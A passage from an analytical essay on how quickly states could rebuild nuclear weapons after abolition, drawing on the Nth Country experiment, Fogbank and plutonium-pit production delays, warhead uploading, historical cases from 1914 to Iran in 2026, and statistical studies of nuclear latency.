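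The physicists completed a first design by the end of 1965 and a final one a year later, after about three man-years of work. It was a plutonium implosion weapon, in which explosives squeeze the core, and was small enough for an aircraft or truck but too big for a missile. A Livermore weapons designer later told them that its yield would have been of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's. They could have finished a simpler uranium weapon much sooner but found implosion more interesting. Two reviewers at the laboratory remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

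The experiment suggests that design would not delay a former nuclear power for long, since it would have its own archives and perhaps some of its old designers. But the evidence is limited, because the three men were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs, saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon (the type that arms most modern missiles) without a test, and did not build anything. The historian Alex Wellerstein stresses in *Weekly Document 8: Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) that designing a bomb on paper is trivial compared with producing the fissile material, casting the explosives and assembling the device without getting killed.

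An appendix to the Livermore report outlines the industry required, assuming a complex with explosives plants and workshops that could make five to ten weapons a year. The largest expense was plutonium. A 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants, enough to make 50 kilograms, would cost about $60 million at 1960s prices and need several hundred staff. A country that had closed its reactors would have to build or restart one before it could use the physicists' design.

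### Skills that nobody wrote down

Building a weapon also takes skills that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down, which sociologists call tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that such skills are crucial to nuclear weapons. They argue that if design work stopped and the designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important, though qualified, sense, because a country that wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the process.

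They drew on the history of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs. They recalled in *The Independent* that its physicists at first expected the main difficulty to be producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many working on engineering tasks the physicists had underestimated. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, adds that building a bomb also requires institutions able to manage a very large construction project.

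This argument fits the Livermore result, because the experiment tested design and most of the lost skills would be in manufacture. It weakens Schell's idea that blueprints could deter blueprints, since a country might keep its drawings but forget how to follow them. However, people who reinvent a weapon already know that it can work, unlike the first builders. Ritchie thinks a disarmed state would probably succeed if it were determined enough to ignore the time and cost. Lost skills would therefore delay rearmament, perhaps by years, but not prevent it.

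The United States has some experience of such a delay. In 2000 it began planning to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead that contains a secret material called Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress, found that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the country's weapons plants, no longer knew how to make Fogbank, because the plants had kept few records of how they made it in the 1980s and almost everyone who understood the process had retired or left. The old facilities were also gone, except for a small pilot plant.

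NNSA allowed two years for relearning how to make Fogbank in a new plant, which opened about a year late. In March 2007 staff found problems with the final batches, and an emergency effort failed to fix them in time. NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year behind schedule, after spending $69 million on the production problems. According to Ford, scientists worked out that the old process had accidentally introduced an impurity that improved the material, and that the new Fogbank was too pure. Better records might not have solved this, because the original makers did not know that the impurity mattered.

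People disagree about how much of the delay to blame on lost knowledge. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, read the audit as evidence of bad management rather than missing expertise. GAO found that NNSA had set an unrealistic construction schedule, stopped work at the pilot plant for a time to pay for other programmes, and put off developing a substitute material. But NNSA acknowledged, in answers the Center published, that retirements had made it harder to recreate the process. Good management could have allowed more time for relearning, but relearning was necessary only because the skills had not been maintained.

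A country rebuilding in an emergency might also avoid the problem by using a different material. NNSA had once dropped the idea of an alternative to Fogbank, partly because the Navy preferred a material that had worked in nuclear tests. In 2007 it began a $23 million effort to develop one, which it expected to certify by the end of 2009. A government facing a rival's first bomb might accept more uncertainty, or choose a simpler weapon that did not need such a material.

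### How slowly plutonium cores came back

Rocky Flats, a plant in Colorado, made the plutonium cores for American weapons until the government closed it in 1989 because of contamination. It was still making cores for the W88, another submarine-launched warhead. Officials at first saw little need for more cores, but later decided they had to replace the ones that inspectors took from the stockpile and dismantled.

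Los Alamos set up a smaller operation and delivered its first new core in 2003. Rocky Flats had used wrought plutonium, while Los Alamos cast it, which slightly changed how the core performed. The United States had stopped nuclear testing in 1992, so scientists had to show that the W88 would still work without exploding one. According to Ford, the first core did not pass NNSA's quality review until 2007. "We could do it after ten years", one expert told him, "but it was really hard." The expert wondered what would happen after 20 or 50 years.

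Production later lapsed again. US law now requires NNSA to make 80 cores a year by 2030, compared with more than 1,000 a year at Rocky Flats during the Cold War. Los Alamos finished the first core approved for a new warhead, the W87-1, in October 2024. In 2025 and 2026 it was still working up to a planned 30 a year. A second plant, at Savannah River in South Carolina, is supposed to make the other 50, but NNSA does not expect the plant to be ready in time and has conceded that the agency will miss the 2030 target.

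This slow recovery probably overstates how long a crash programme would take. The United States has thousands of warheads and no urgent need for new cores, and its plants have to meet much stricter safety rules than Rocky Flats did. In a crisis a president might waive some rules and accept a less demanding design. But Los Alamos has had money, plutonium and experienced staff throughout, and a country that had closed its whole weapons complex decades earlier would start with less.

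### Keeping a dormant complex alive

A virtual arsenal is supposed to avoid these delays by keeping the plants and people ready. Staff at Los Alamos and Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, told Ford that the people would be harder to keep than the plants. They described weapons design as partly an art, which newcomers learn by working beside experienced designers. One scientist thought almost any equipment could be rebuilt with enough money, but lost knowledge might never be recovered.

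In the late 1990s, about 34% of scientists and engineers in the American weapons complex were over 50, compared with 20% nationally, and around 60% of the designers at Los Alamos were between 50 and 65. The laboratories were also struggling to recruit. During the Cold War they could offer difficult problems and a sense of national importance, but a job preparing for weapons that nobody intended to build would offer less of both. Some disarmament advocates like the prospect of losing these skills, because nuclear powers might then disarm more completely than they meant to. Ford objects that countries would lose skills at different rates, so one might keep them while its rival did not.

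Other nuclear powers have tried to keep their staff in practice. Britain stretches its warhead projects into slow production runs. Russia's warheads last no more than 10 or 15 years, so its staff have steady work remanufacturing them. France, according to Ford's interviewees, tested a simplified warhead in the 1990s that would be easier to make without further tests. Only the French approach would transfer easily to a world without nuclear weapons, because the other two depend on having real warheads to work on. The choice of design also matters a great deal, and one American expert compared it to choosing between rebuilding an F-22 fighter from scratch and rebuilding a biplane.

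Idle capacity is expensive as well. GAO found that the Pantex plant in Texas spent $24 million in a year on keeping one production line ready, including maintaining its technicians' skills, while the Fogbank delay prevented it from starting to assemble refurbished W76s. Cutting output saves little because most of the costs are fixed. Ford cites a study of the early 1990s, when the United States halved its rate of weapons production with hardly any effect on the size or cost of the complex. A legislature might not keep paying for idle capacity for decades without a visible threat. The Nevada test site was supposed to be able to resume underground testing within two years of an order, but Ford reports that it was probably less ready than that.

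### From the separate steps to a lead time

The table lists the most useful public figures. They come from different kinds of work, so their sum would not be a lead time.

| Step | Public figure | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium for one bomb | 4 to 70 days with a working plant of 25,000 units a year | Calculation above |
| A basic design | About 3 years for two or three physicists without secrets | National Security Archive, 2025, on work of 1964–67 |
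| Plutonium cores for a demanding warhead | 4 years from first new core to approval | Ford, 2010 |
| A lost material and the first refurbished warhead | 8 years from the start of planning | GAO, 2009 |
| Return to underground testing | 2 years on paper | Ford, 2010 |
| Aircraft and missiles | No general figure; short if the state keeps suitable ones for conventional use | Ford, 2010 |
| Crews and command | No general figure | Ford, 2010 |

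Several steps can go on at once, so the slowest chain sets the lead time. Suppose enrichment takes two months and making the core takes another two, while other workers take five months to make the explosives and electronics. Assembly then takes one month, so the first weapon is ready after six months. Having the uranium in store from the beginning would not shorten this, because the state would still have to wait for the explosives and electronics. A short breakout time therefore does not guarantee a short lead time, and a treaty that removed the uranium might slow this state less than one that removed its explosives plant.

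Delivery could be the slowest step for a state that wanted missiles. Ford thinks a state could fairly easily keep some aircraft able to carry nuclear weapons if pilots trained for the task occasionally. Missiles would be harder to keep unless the state also used them to carry conventional warheads. Crews can lose the habit of handling nuclear weapons carefully even while the weapons exist. In 2007 an American B-52 bomber flew for several hours with nuclear-armed cruise missiles that nobody knew were aboard, and the Air Force concluded that the mistake happened because it had paid less attention to nuclear work since 1991.

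Commentators sometimes give a single figure for a whole country. GIS Reports' *Nuclear deterrence after arms control collapse*, for instance, claims that South Korea, Japan and Taiwan could acquire nuclear weapons in less than two years, but does not break this estimate into steps or explain the calculation. Two years is plausible for a few simple bombs in a country with advanced industry, but the American experience suggests that a reliable missile force would take much longer.

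### Warheads already in storage

The fastest way to enlarge a nuclear force is to put stored warheads back on missiles already in service, which planners call uploading. The United States has deliberately kept this option since the end of the Cold War. Under the "lead and hedge" policy of the Clinton administration's 1994 Nuclear Posture Review, the country would lead in reducing deployed weapons but keep a large reserve of warheads, and missiles and bombers able to carry them, in case relations with Russia worsened. The Bush administration wanted to rely less on stored warheads and more on factories over time. In 2010 the Obama administration also expected modernized plants to allow a smaller reserve. The slow return of warhead core production has made it difficult to replace stored warheads with manufacturing capacity.

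The New START treaty, which expired on 5 February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, under its own counting rules. Most public estimates of how many warheads each could add to its existing missiles and bombers predate the expiry, but the weapons have changed little. Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2023 that the two countries could each roughly double their deployed strategic forces. In 2025 the Federation put the American stockpile at about 3,700 warheads, with some 1,770 deployed and 1,930 in reserve.

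The United States has 400 land-based Minuteman missiles, each carrying one warhead. About half could carry three, which would add about 400 warheads. The Trident missiles on American submarines can carry eight each but usually carry four or five, so they could take several hundred more in total. Bombers would be quickest to arm because crews can load them at their bases. Submarines have to return to port, and crews have to open the land-based silos one at a time, so loading everything would probably take many months. Some stored warheads would also need fresh components. Sandia had to redesign its production of neutron generators, which help start the chain reaction, when officials decided in the 1990s that it might also have to supply the inactive stockpile.

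Even so, uploading is much faster than manufacture. At the full target rate of 80 cores a year, Los Alamos and Savannah River would need about 24 years to make as many cores as the United States already has in reserve warheads. Mazarr's virtual arsenal would keep much of this advantage because it stores warheads, while members of Schell's would give it up and depend on whatever manufacturing skills they had kept.

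## Historical cases of latent forces and mobilization races

No country has abolished its nuclear weapons and then raced a rival to rebuild them, so every historical case matches only part of the argument. The armies of 1914 raced to mobilize, but they were moving reservists by train rather than building nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 and resumed in 1961, but they kept their arsenals throughout. By about 1990 India and Pakistan could each assemble a bomb in days, though neither had ever given one up. Iran had much of the material for a bomb when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear facilities in 2025, but its enemies already had nuclear weapons.

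### The mobilizations of July and August 1914

In peacetime the continental powers kept only part of their armies in uniform. The rest were reservists, trained civilians who would report to a depot when called up and then travel to the frontier by rail. Germany and France could each have their armies in place in a little over two weeks. Russia needed about six weeks to bring up its whole army because it had longer distances and fewer railways, though it could attack with part of it much sooner. Nobody could call up millions of men in secret, but the first preparations were harder for other governments to interpret.

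Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Russia, Serbia's protector, had begun preparatory measures two days earlier. On 29 July the Tsar approved general mobilization, but that evening he changed it to a partial mobilization against Austria. The next day he gave way to his generals and ordered general mobilization after all. On 31 July Germany demanded that Russia stop mobilizing within twelve hours. On 1 August Germany and France both mobilized and Germany declared war on Russia. German troops invaded Belgium on 4 August, five days after the Tsar's final order.

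The war plans made mobilizing second seem ruinous. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and planned to beat France in about six weeks, before the Russian army was fully assembled. Each day that Russia mobilized while Germany waited left less time to do this. The plan also required German troops to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège in the first few days, so German mobilization led almost directly to an invasion. In Paris, the French commander, Joseph Joffre, warned his government that France would lose 15 to 20 kilometres of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists.

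In the passages from *Arms and Influence* that Isegoria reprints, Schelling pointed out that a country took the same steps to prepare for defense as for attack, so an enemy could not tell which it was doing. Russia had an especially bad choice between full mobilization, which threatened Germany, and partial mobilization, which left Russia exposed because its staff could not convert it into a full one. Schelling compared the mobilization system to rush hour at Grand Central station, where any pause would cause confusion.

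The timetables may have been less rigid than the generals claimed. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser briefly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war, and told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the army east instead. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. The general who had run the railway section later published a book to show that he could have redirected the army.

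Historians disagree about how much mobilization plans caused the First World War. A. J. P. Taylor blamed the plans in *War by Timetable* (1969). Stephen Van Evera, in "The Cult of the Offensive" (1984), put more weight on a general belief that attackers had the advantage, which made haste look essential. Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders were willing to go to war, partly because they feared Russia would be too strong once it finished its army reforms in about 1917. On his account, the timetables affected when the fighting began more than whether it did. Marc Trachtenberg, in "The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914" (1990), denied that ministers lost control of military plans they did not understand. He thought the Russians knew general mobilization meant war, and ordered it because they had concluded that war was coming anyway.

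These readings have different implications for a rearmament race. If Taylor is right, a race can produce a war that nobody chose, and slower procedures might have prevented the war in 1914. Fischer's account is closer to Powell's commitment problem, and slower trains would not have removed Germany's fear of a stronger Russia. On Trachtenberg's account, the race is mainly a symptom of a crisis that has already gone wrong. His argument about what ministers knew is persuasive, but the timetables may still have mattered, because leaders who believed war was likely also thought it too dangerous to wait.

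The military planners of 1914 were largely wrong about what haste would gain them. Germany mobilized efficiently and still failed to defeat France, and Russia attacked sooner than the Germans expected and lost badly at Tannenberg. The belief that moving first would be decisive affected the crisis before anyone could test it. A government with the world's first ten rebuilt nuclear bombs might be equally mistaken about what those bombs could do.

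Schelling thought that 1914 would have gone differently if the powers had been islands, since an invader would have had to cross a hundred miles of rough water. The United States was close to that position in September 1939. Hardly any of the munitions its forces later used existed yet, but two oceans protected its factories, so it could rearm after the war had started. This latent strength did not deter Japan, whose leaders knew that American shipyards would soon outbuild theirs and attacked in December 1941 while their navy was still strong. Protected factories enabled the United States to win a long war, but the case fits well with Waltz's doubt that they can deter one.

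In 1966 Schelling also warned that readiness can be dangerous when a country cannot sustain it. His example was Israel, whose reserve was so large that mobilizing it took most able-bodied workers out of the economy. Once they had called it up, Israel's leaders would soon have to choose between attacking and sending the troops home. In May 1967 Egypt moved its army into Sinai and Israel called up its reserves, and on 5 June Israel attacked. Egypt's blockade of the Straits of Tiran also put pressure on Israel, in addition to the economic strain of staying mobilized. A country could keep rebuilt bombs ready for longer than it could keep reservists mobilized, so this strain should create less pressure to attack in a nuclear rearmament race.

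### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, then the only nuclear powers, stopped testing in the autumn of 1958 without agreed inspections, while their diplomats negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, but promised to give notice before testing again. Each side now held in reserve the ability to carry out test explosions, which depended on prepared sites, instruments, aircraft and teams of scientists.

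Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists on 10 July 1961, during a growing crisis over Berlin, that testing would resume in the autumn. Andrei Sakharov, one of the leading designers, passed him a note objecting, and Khrushchev scolded him publicly. Moscow announced the decision at the end of August and set off its first explosion on 1 September. More than fifty followed in about two months, including a 50-megaton bomb on 30 October, the largest ever exploded. American officials concluded that the Soviets must have spent months preparing a series on this scale while the talks in Geneva were still going on.

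President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first, a small explosion at a largely ready site in Nevada, took place ten days later. The atmospheric tests that the weapons laboratories and the armed forces most wanted did not begin until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet resumption. Rockets failed during several of the high-altitude tests that summer, and one failure wrecked the launch pad on Johnston Island in the Pacific. The first American explosion came two weeks after the Soviet resumption, but that interval was a poor guide to when the useful programme would start.

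In a broadcast on 2 March 1962, Kennedy explained why he would not accept another uninspected moratorium, even if the United States stayed constantly ready to test. He said good scientists would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never take place, and laboratories could not be kept on standby for years in case another country broke an agreement. His government had studied the option and found it impossible. Staff at Los Alamos and Sandia told Ford much the same almost fifty years later.

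Kennedy was defending an unpopular decision to test in the atmosphere, so he had a reason to make the alternative sound hopeless. After the 1963 treaty banned atmospheric tests, the United States paid for a programme to stay ready to resume them, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff had made this a condition of supporting the treaty. Readiness was therefore possible, at least for some years, when the military insisted on it and underground testing gave the laboratories real work. With a virtual arsenal, the military might still insist on readiness, but the laboratories might not have comparable work to do.

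The United States lost months of test results because it was not ready to resume testing. The Soviet Union lost less because it chose the date and could prepare without telling its own public, although it took the blame for ending the moratorium. Both countries could still retaliate, and the United States still had many times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. In a disarmed world, a country that took eight months longer to build weapons might have given its rival a nuclear monopoly for that time.

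### India and Pakistan before May 1998

India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device in 1974 and did not test again for 24 years. Pakistan enriched uranium at Kahuta, near Islamabad, and could probably build a bomb by the second half of the 1980s. Neither government admitted to having weapons, but in early 1987 A. Q. Khan, who ran Kahuta, told an Indian journalist that Pakistan had the bomb. In 1990 the first President Bush could no longer certify to Congress that Pakistan had no nuclear device, which cut off most American aid. The CIA director said in 1993 that each country could assemble weapons within a very short time.

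The plants were vulnerable early on. Indian officials reportedly considered attacking Kahuta in the first half of the 1980s, and Pakistan could have threatened Indian reactors in return. At the end of 1988 the two prime ministers signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 their governments have exchanged lists of those installations every January. Both countries thus accepted some risk of revealing targets, although neither could be sure the other's list was complete.

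The arrangement faced its hardest test in the spring of 1990. India accused Pakistan of arming rebels in Kashmir, and both armies moved troops. President Bush sent Robert Gates, his deputy national security adviser, to calm both governments. The journalist Seymour Hersh later reported in *The New Yorker* that American intelligence agencies believed Pakistan had prepared nuclear weapons for delivery by aircraft. The American ambassadors to both countries said in 1994 that they had seen no evidence of this, and some officials doubted that either army had been about to attack.

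Devin Hagerty, in *The Consequences of Nuclear Proliferation* (1998), thought nuclear deterrence had worked in 1990 without deployed weapons. Each government knew that the other could probably put a few bombs together, and could not be confident of destroying them all first. This is the best historical support for Schell's general idea, though both countries held finished parts, which is closer to Mazarr's scheme than to a world of blueprints and factories. The evidence that deterrence prevented a war is also weak if neither side intended to start one.

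George Perkovich proposed in 1993 that India and Pakistan formally accept what he called non-weaponized deterrence, in which each would rely on its ability to build weapons without deploying any. His later history, *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999), helps explain why such deterrence did not last. He found that ambitious scientists, the desire for international standing and politicians' moral doubts shaped Indian decisions more than calculations of the military balance did. If so, India was kept from testing partly by the balance between latent forces and partly by its leaders' ambivalence. The restraint could therefore end when less ambivalent leaders took office.

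In late 1995 American satellites detected preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, India's test site, and the United States persuaded the government not to go ahead. The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party formed a government in March 1998 and ordered tests within weeks. This time the engineers worked largely at night and kept the site looking normal, and American intelligence missed the preparations. India tested on 11 and 13 May. Pakistan, which had dug its test tunnels years before, tested on 28 May, 17 days after India's first explosion. The United States had offered it aid if it refrained.

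Pakistan responded about as quickly as an advocate of virtual arsenals could hope, and India never had a period in which it alone could have used a bomb. But the prospect of a quick response did not stop India from testing, because its leaders had motives that a matching test would not remove, such as prestige and fear of China. Ford's complaint that writers on reconstitution neglect such motives is justified here. Open possession did not bring calm either, since the two countries fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir the next year.

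### Iran's programme before June 2025

Iran is the most recent case and has the most detailed public estimates, which the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) summarizes. According to American intelligence, Iran stopped a programme to design a warhead in late 2003 but kept developing its enrichment plants. A 2015 agreement limited enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew from it in 2018, and from July 2019 inspectors found Iran exceeding the agreement's limits. The IAEA estimated in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

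Under the 2015 limits, Iran would have needed at least a year to produce the uranium for one bomb. By March 2022 an American official put this at as little as a week. The estimated time for all the other steps, from making a uranium metal core to perfecting the detonators, stayed at about a year. Because Iran could do this work in parallel with enrichment, its lead time was still around a year. The enrichment time, which was the figure politicians quoted, had fallen about fiftyfold without much change in how soon Iran could have a weapon. In 2023 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave a shorter lead time of several months, but did not explain his assumptions.

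Inspectors could see much of this, but not all, because Iran had kept them out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021. They had made hundreds of visits a year, with more than 1,000 person-days of work, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* Iran's intentions were less clear than the state of its uranium. Just before the strikes, the Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* described Iran as on the threshold of nuclear weapons, with officials openly debating whether a deterrent would make the country safer.

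### The strikes and the missing uranium

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* points out that such a finding does not establish that a country has a secret weapons programme. The same day, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. On 22 June American bombers and cruise missiles struck Isfahan and the main enrichment sites, Natanz and Fordow.

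Officials then disagreed about how far the attack had set Iran back. The CSIS article *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* attributes some of the confusion to people answering different questions, since rebuilding an industry and making one bomb take different amounts of time. Al-Monitor (2025) reported that a leaked initial assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at only several months, and that the Pentagon soon gave a longer estimate. JNS, a news agency that covers Israel, relayed Reuters' account of American intelligence's estimate for a finished weapon, and in another article reported the Israeli army's estimate for the whole programme.

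| Who made the estimate | What they estimated | Time |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, before the strikes | From a decision to a bomb | 3 to 6 months |
| US intelligence, after the strikes | From a decision to a bomb | 9 to 12 months |
| Defense Intelligence Agency, June 2025, low confidence | Setback to the programme | Several months |
| Pentagon, July 2025 | Setback to the programme | 1 to 2 years |
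| Israeli army, after the strikes | Rebuilding the programme | More than 2 years |

By American estimates, the strikes added three to nine months to Iran's lead time. That is a modest gain if Iran had already decided to build a bomb, and rather more valuable if it had not. The lead time does not shrink as months pass, because it is measured from a decision that Iran may not have made. Reuters reported in *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026) that the American estimate was unchanged in May 2026.

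By then there had been another war, which began on 28 February 2026 when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Trump's stated aims included preventing an Iranian nuclear weapon and destroying Iran's missiles and missile industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran’s Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026). The attacks mostly hit conventional forces. The IAEA saw in satellite pictures that entrance buildings at Natanz were damaged and a heavy water plant at Khondab was severely damaged, but neither changed the estimated time Iran would need to make a bomb. In May the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, told senators that Iran was a few weeks from weapons-grade uranium and would then need months to make a weapon, according to a report in a Carnegie Endowment news digest.

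Nobody outside Iran has verified where the 60% uranium is. Grossi said in April 2026 that most of it was probably still at Isfahan (Israel National News, *IAEA chief*, 2026). Much of it is thought to be in tunnels there. Iran's foreign minister said that the country's enriched uranium was under rubble and that he had no plan to recover it. Before the February attacks, the Arms Control Association found no evidence that Iran was digging it out. The IAEA did notice regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance around that time and asked to inspect, but Iran refused.

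In September 2025 Iran agreed to bring inspectors back, but it ended the agreement after ten weeks. A year later the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council (Weiss, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, 2026). In November 2026 Iran told the agency that it would not discuss inspections while Trump was threatening further attacks. The Associated Press also reported Iranian complaints about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on the programme (*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The agency still did not know exactly where the fourth enrichment plant was, or whether it contained any uranium (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

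The strikes lengthened Iran's lead time, but they probably lengthened the detection delay too. Before June 2025, inspectors had a good chance of noticing if Iran moved its 60% enriched uranium. Since then, other governments have had to rely on satellites and spies. If Iran has enough working centrifuges at an undiscovered site, the strikes may have added less warning time than they seemed to.

### What Iran has rebuilt

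Grossi said in October 2026 that he saw no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the nuclear sites damaged in the attacks, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). This does not rule out work elsewhere. According to the same newspaper, the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, reported in November that Iran was building a fortified tunnel complex at Behjatabad, between Isfahan and Natanz. Excavators first appeared there in December 2025, and the group found the pace of work unusual. It thought the site might be for missiles but could not exclude a nuclear purpose.

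Iran's missiles provide clearer evidence of regeneration. In November 2026, American intelligence estimated with low confidence that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 ballistic missiles, although it had fired more than 2,200 since February. Western intelligence estimated that its factories were making about 50 a month, half the prewar rate. World Israel News relayed both estimates in *Iran has 2,500 ballistic missiles in arsenal, US intel believes* (2026). At 50 a month, Iran would need almost four years to replace the missiles it had fired, but it could recover usable ones much faster. Some of its apparent recovery came from digging out the entrances to tunnels where missiles had survived, and new production used parts stored before the war.

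### Did latency or exposure bring on the attack?

On one reading, Iran's latency invited attack. Iran was close enough to a bomb to alarm its enemies but had no bomb to deter them. Theories of preventive war predict that a rival will strike in this situation. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes Israel's attack to fear of a nuclear-armed Iran.

The timing fits less well. Since at least 2022, Iran had been about a week from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb, yet nobody bombed its enrichment plants until 2025. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation expert quoted in Scientific American, saw no evidence that Iran was close to a weapon. The Arms Control Association, in *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes*, also doubted that imminent weaponization explained the attack, because Israel's first round of strikes hit only one nuclear site, Natanz. Israel had meanwhile damaged Iran's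 air defences in 2024 and badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran relied on to threaten Israel in return. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, the cost of a preventive war may have fallen more than the threat had risen.

Another reading is that the fault lay in too little protection and secrecy. Israel and the United States knew where the main plants were, partly because Iran had declared them to inspectors. The most hidden or deeply buried parts of the programme seem to have survived best. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence official, told Reuters, in a report that Aaj News carried as *US intelligence*, that the uranium was probably in underground sites that American bombs could not penetrate. American officials were considering ground raids to seize it. But Fordow was severely damaged even though it lies beneath a mountain. Containers of uranium are easier to protect than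 halls full of centrifuges, which need power, ventilation and regular access for staff.

Better protection might have made the strikes less effective, but it is less likely to have prevented them. Since June 2025 Iran has kept its programme far more secret, and its enemies have gone to war again. In November 2026 they were considering a new assault. *U.S. and Israel considering new assault on Iran, sources say* (CBS News) cited anonymous sources who mentioned Israeli concern about how fast Iran was moving military and nuclear work underground. A country that starts burying its plants in a crisis gives its rival a reason to attack before the work is finished. Under an abolition treaty, states could bury their plants while relations were still good, which would be much safer.

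Iran's latency probably made its programme a target, while exposure and weak conventional defences made the risks of attacking it acceptable. But Iran did not belong to a disarmament agreement with a recognized right to rearm, and it denied wanting a bomb, so it could not openly threaten to build one in response to a violation. Its attackers also feared Iranian factories far less than two equal, disarmed rivals might fear each other's.

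### Comparing the cases

The countries that responded quickly had all prepared. France mobilized within hours in 1914 because its staff had spent years on the timetable, the United States had a test site nearly ready in 1961, and Pakistan had its tunnels ready in 1998. This supports the proponents' claim that a state can answer a rival quickly if it has prepared. The American experience in 1961 and 1962 suggests that a state's first visible response can come long before a useful one.

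Russia mobilized in 1914, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961 and India tested in 1998, even though each expected a response. These cases count against the hope that a prepared rival will deter anyone from starting, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because successful deterrence rarely leaves a dramatic event for historians to study. The testing moratorium that the Soviet Union broke in 1961 had held for almost three years. India also prepared to test in 1995 and did not, though American pressure explains that better than fear of Pakistan does.

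Vulnerability distinguishes the violent cases from the peaceful ones better than speed does. In 1914 the general staffs believed that whoever mobilized late would lose the war, and Iran's enemies could wreck its plants without facing nuclear retaliation. In 1961 neither superpower could disarm the other by testing first. By 1998 India could not count on destroying Pakistan's bombs, and Pakistan matched India's tests within three weeks without a war. This pattern agrees with the earlier calculations, in which the danger of a monopoly depended on how many independent sites the slower side had. But the cases are too few, and differ in too many other ways, to establish a general rule.

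The focus on crises such as the mobilizations of 1914 may make latent forces look more dangerous than they are. A fair test would also include uneventful cases. During the Balkan crisis of 1912 and 1913, Austria-Hungary and Russia both strengthened their forces near their common border, then stood down. Sweden worked towards a bomb and dropped the project in the 1960s without anyone attacking it. Japan has had large amounts of separated plutonium for decades.

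Even a complete set of cases would be an imperfect guide to a world without nuclear weapons, because every latent force since 1945 has existed while other countries had nuclear arsenals. Those countries sometimes used their influence to stop a race, as the United States did in South Asia in 1990 and 1995. After abolition, the mediators would also lack finished weapons and might be rushing to build their own.

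## Statistical studies and war games on latent capability

Statistical studies can include the uneventful cases that historians tend to skip. Several political scientists have collected data on countries that could make the material for a bomb, including those that nobody attacked, and compared how often they got into conflicts.

### Who counts as latent

*Almost Nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) introduced the Nuclear Latency dataset, which covers 1939 to 2012. It lists plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, because fissile material is usually the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. The first version had 241 plants in 31 countries, and ten of those countries went on to build nuclear weapons. About 40% of the plants were laboratory-scale.

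Earlier counts of latent states ranged from 34 to 69, depending on what the analysts measured. An index by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, based on general technical and industrial indicators, gave Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela its highest score for 2001, although none of them could make fissile material. Counting plants that make fissile material avoids that mistake but leaves out the other steps in making a weapon.

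Fuhrmann and Tkach used the dataset to test whether latent states were challenged less. They looked at pairs of countries, year by year from 1945 to 2000, and recorded whether one had started a militarized dispute with the other, including threats and shows of force as well as fighting. They treated a country as latent if it had at least one plant running, however small, and no nuclear weapons. With other factors held at their averages, a latent country was nearly 40% less likely to be the target of a dispute.

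This result held when they controlled for whether the target was trying to build a bomb. They also found at first that latent states were 77% more likely to start disputes, but the evidence for this disappeared once they controlled for active weapons programmes. They called their findings far from definitive and said more work was needed to tell whether latency caused the reduction or merely accompanied it.

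Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark reached a less favourable result in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017). They also studied enrichment and reprocessing, but with a different research design and a range of military and bargaining outcomes. When they looked only at violent disputes, they found no significant relationship between latency and being a target. They concluded that "latency by itself provides few security benefits."

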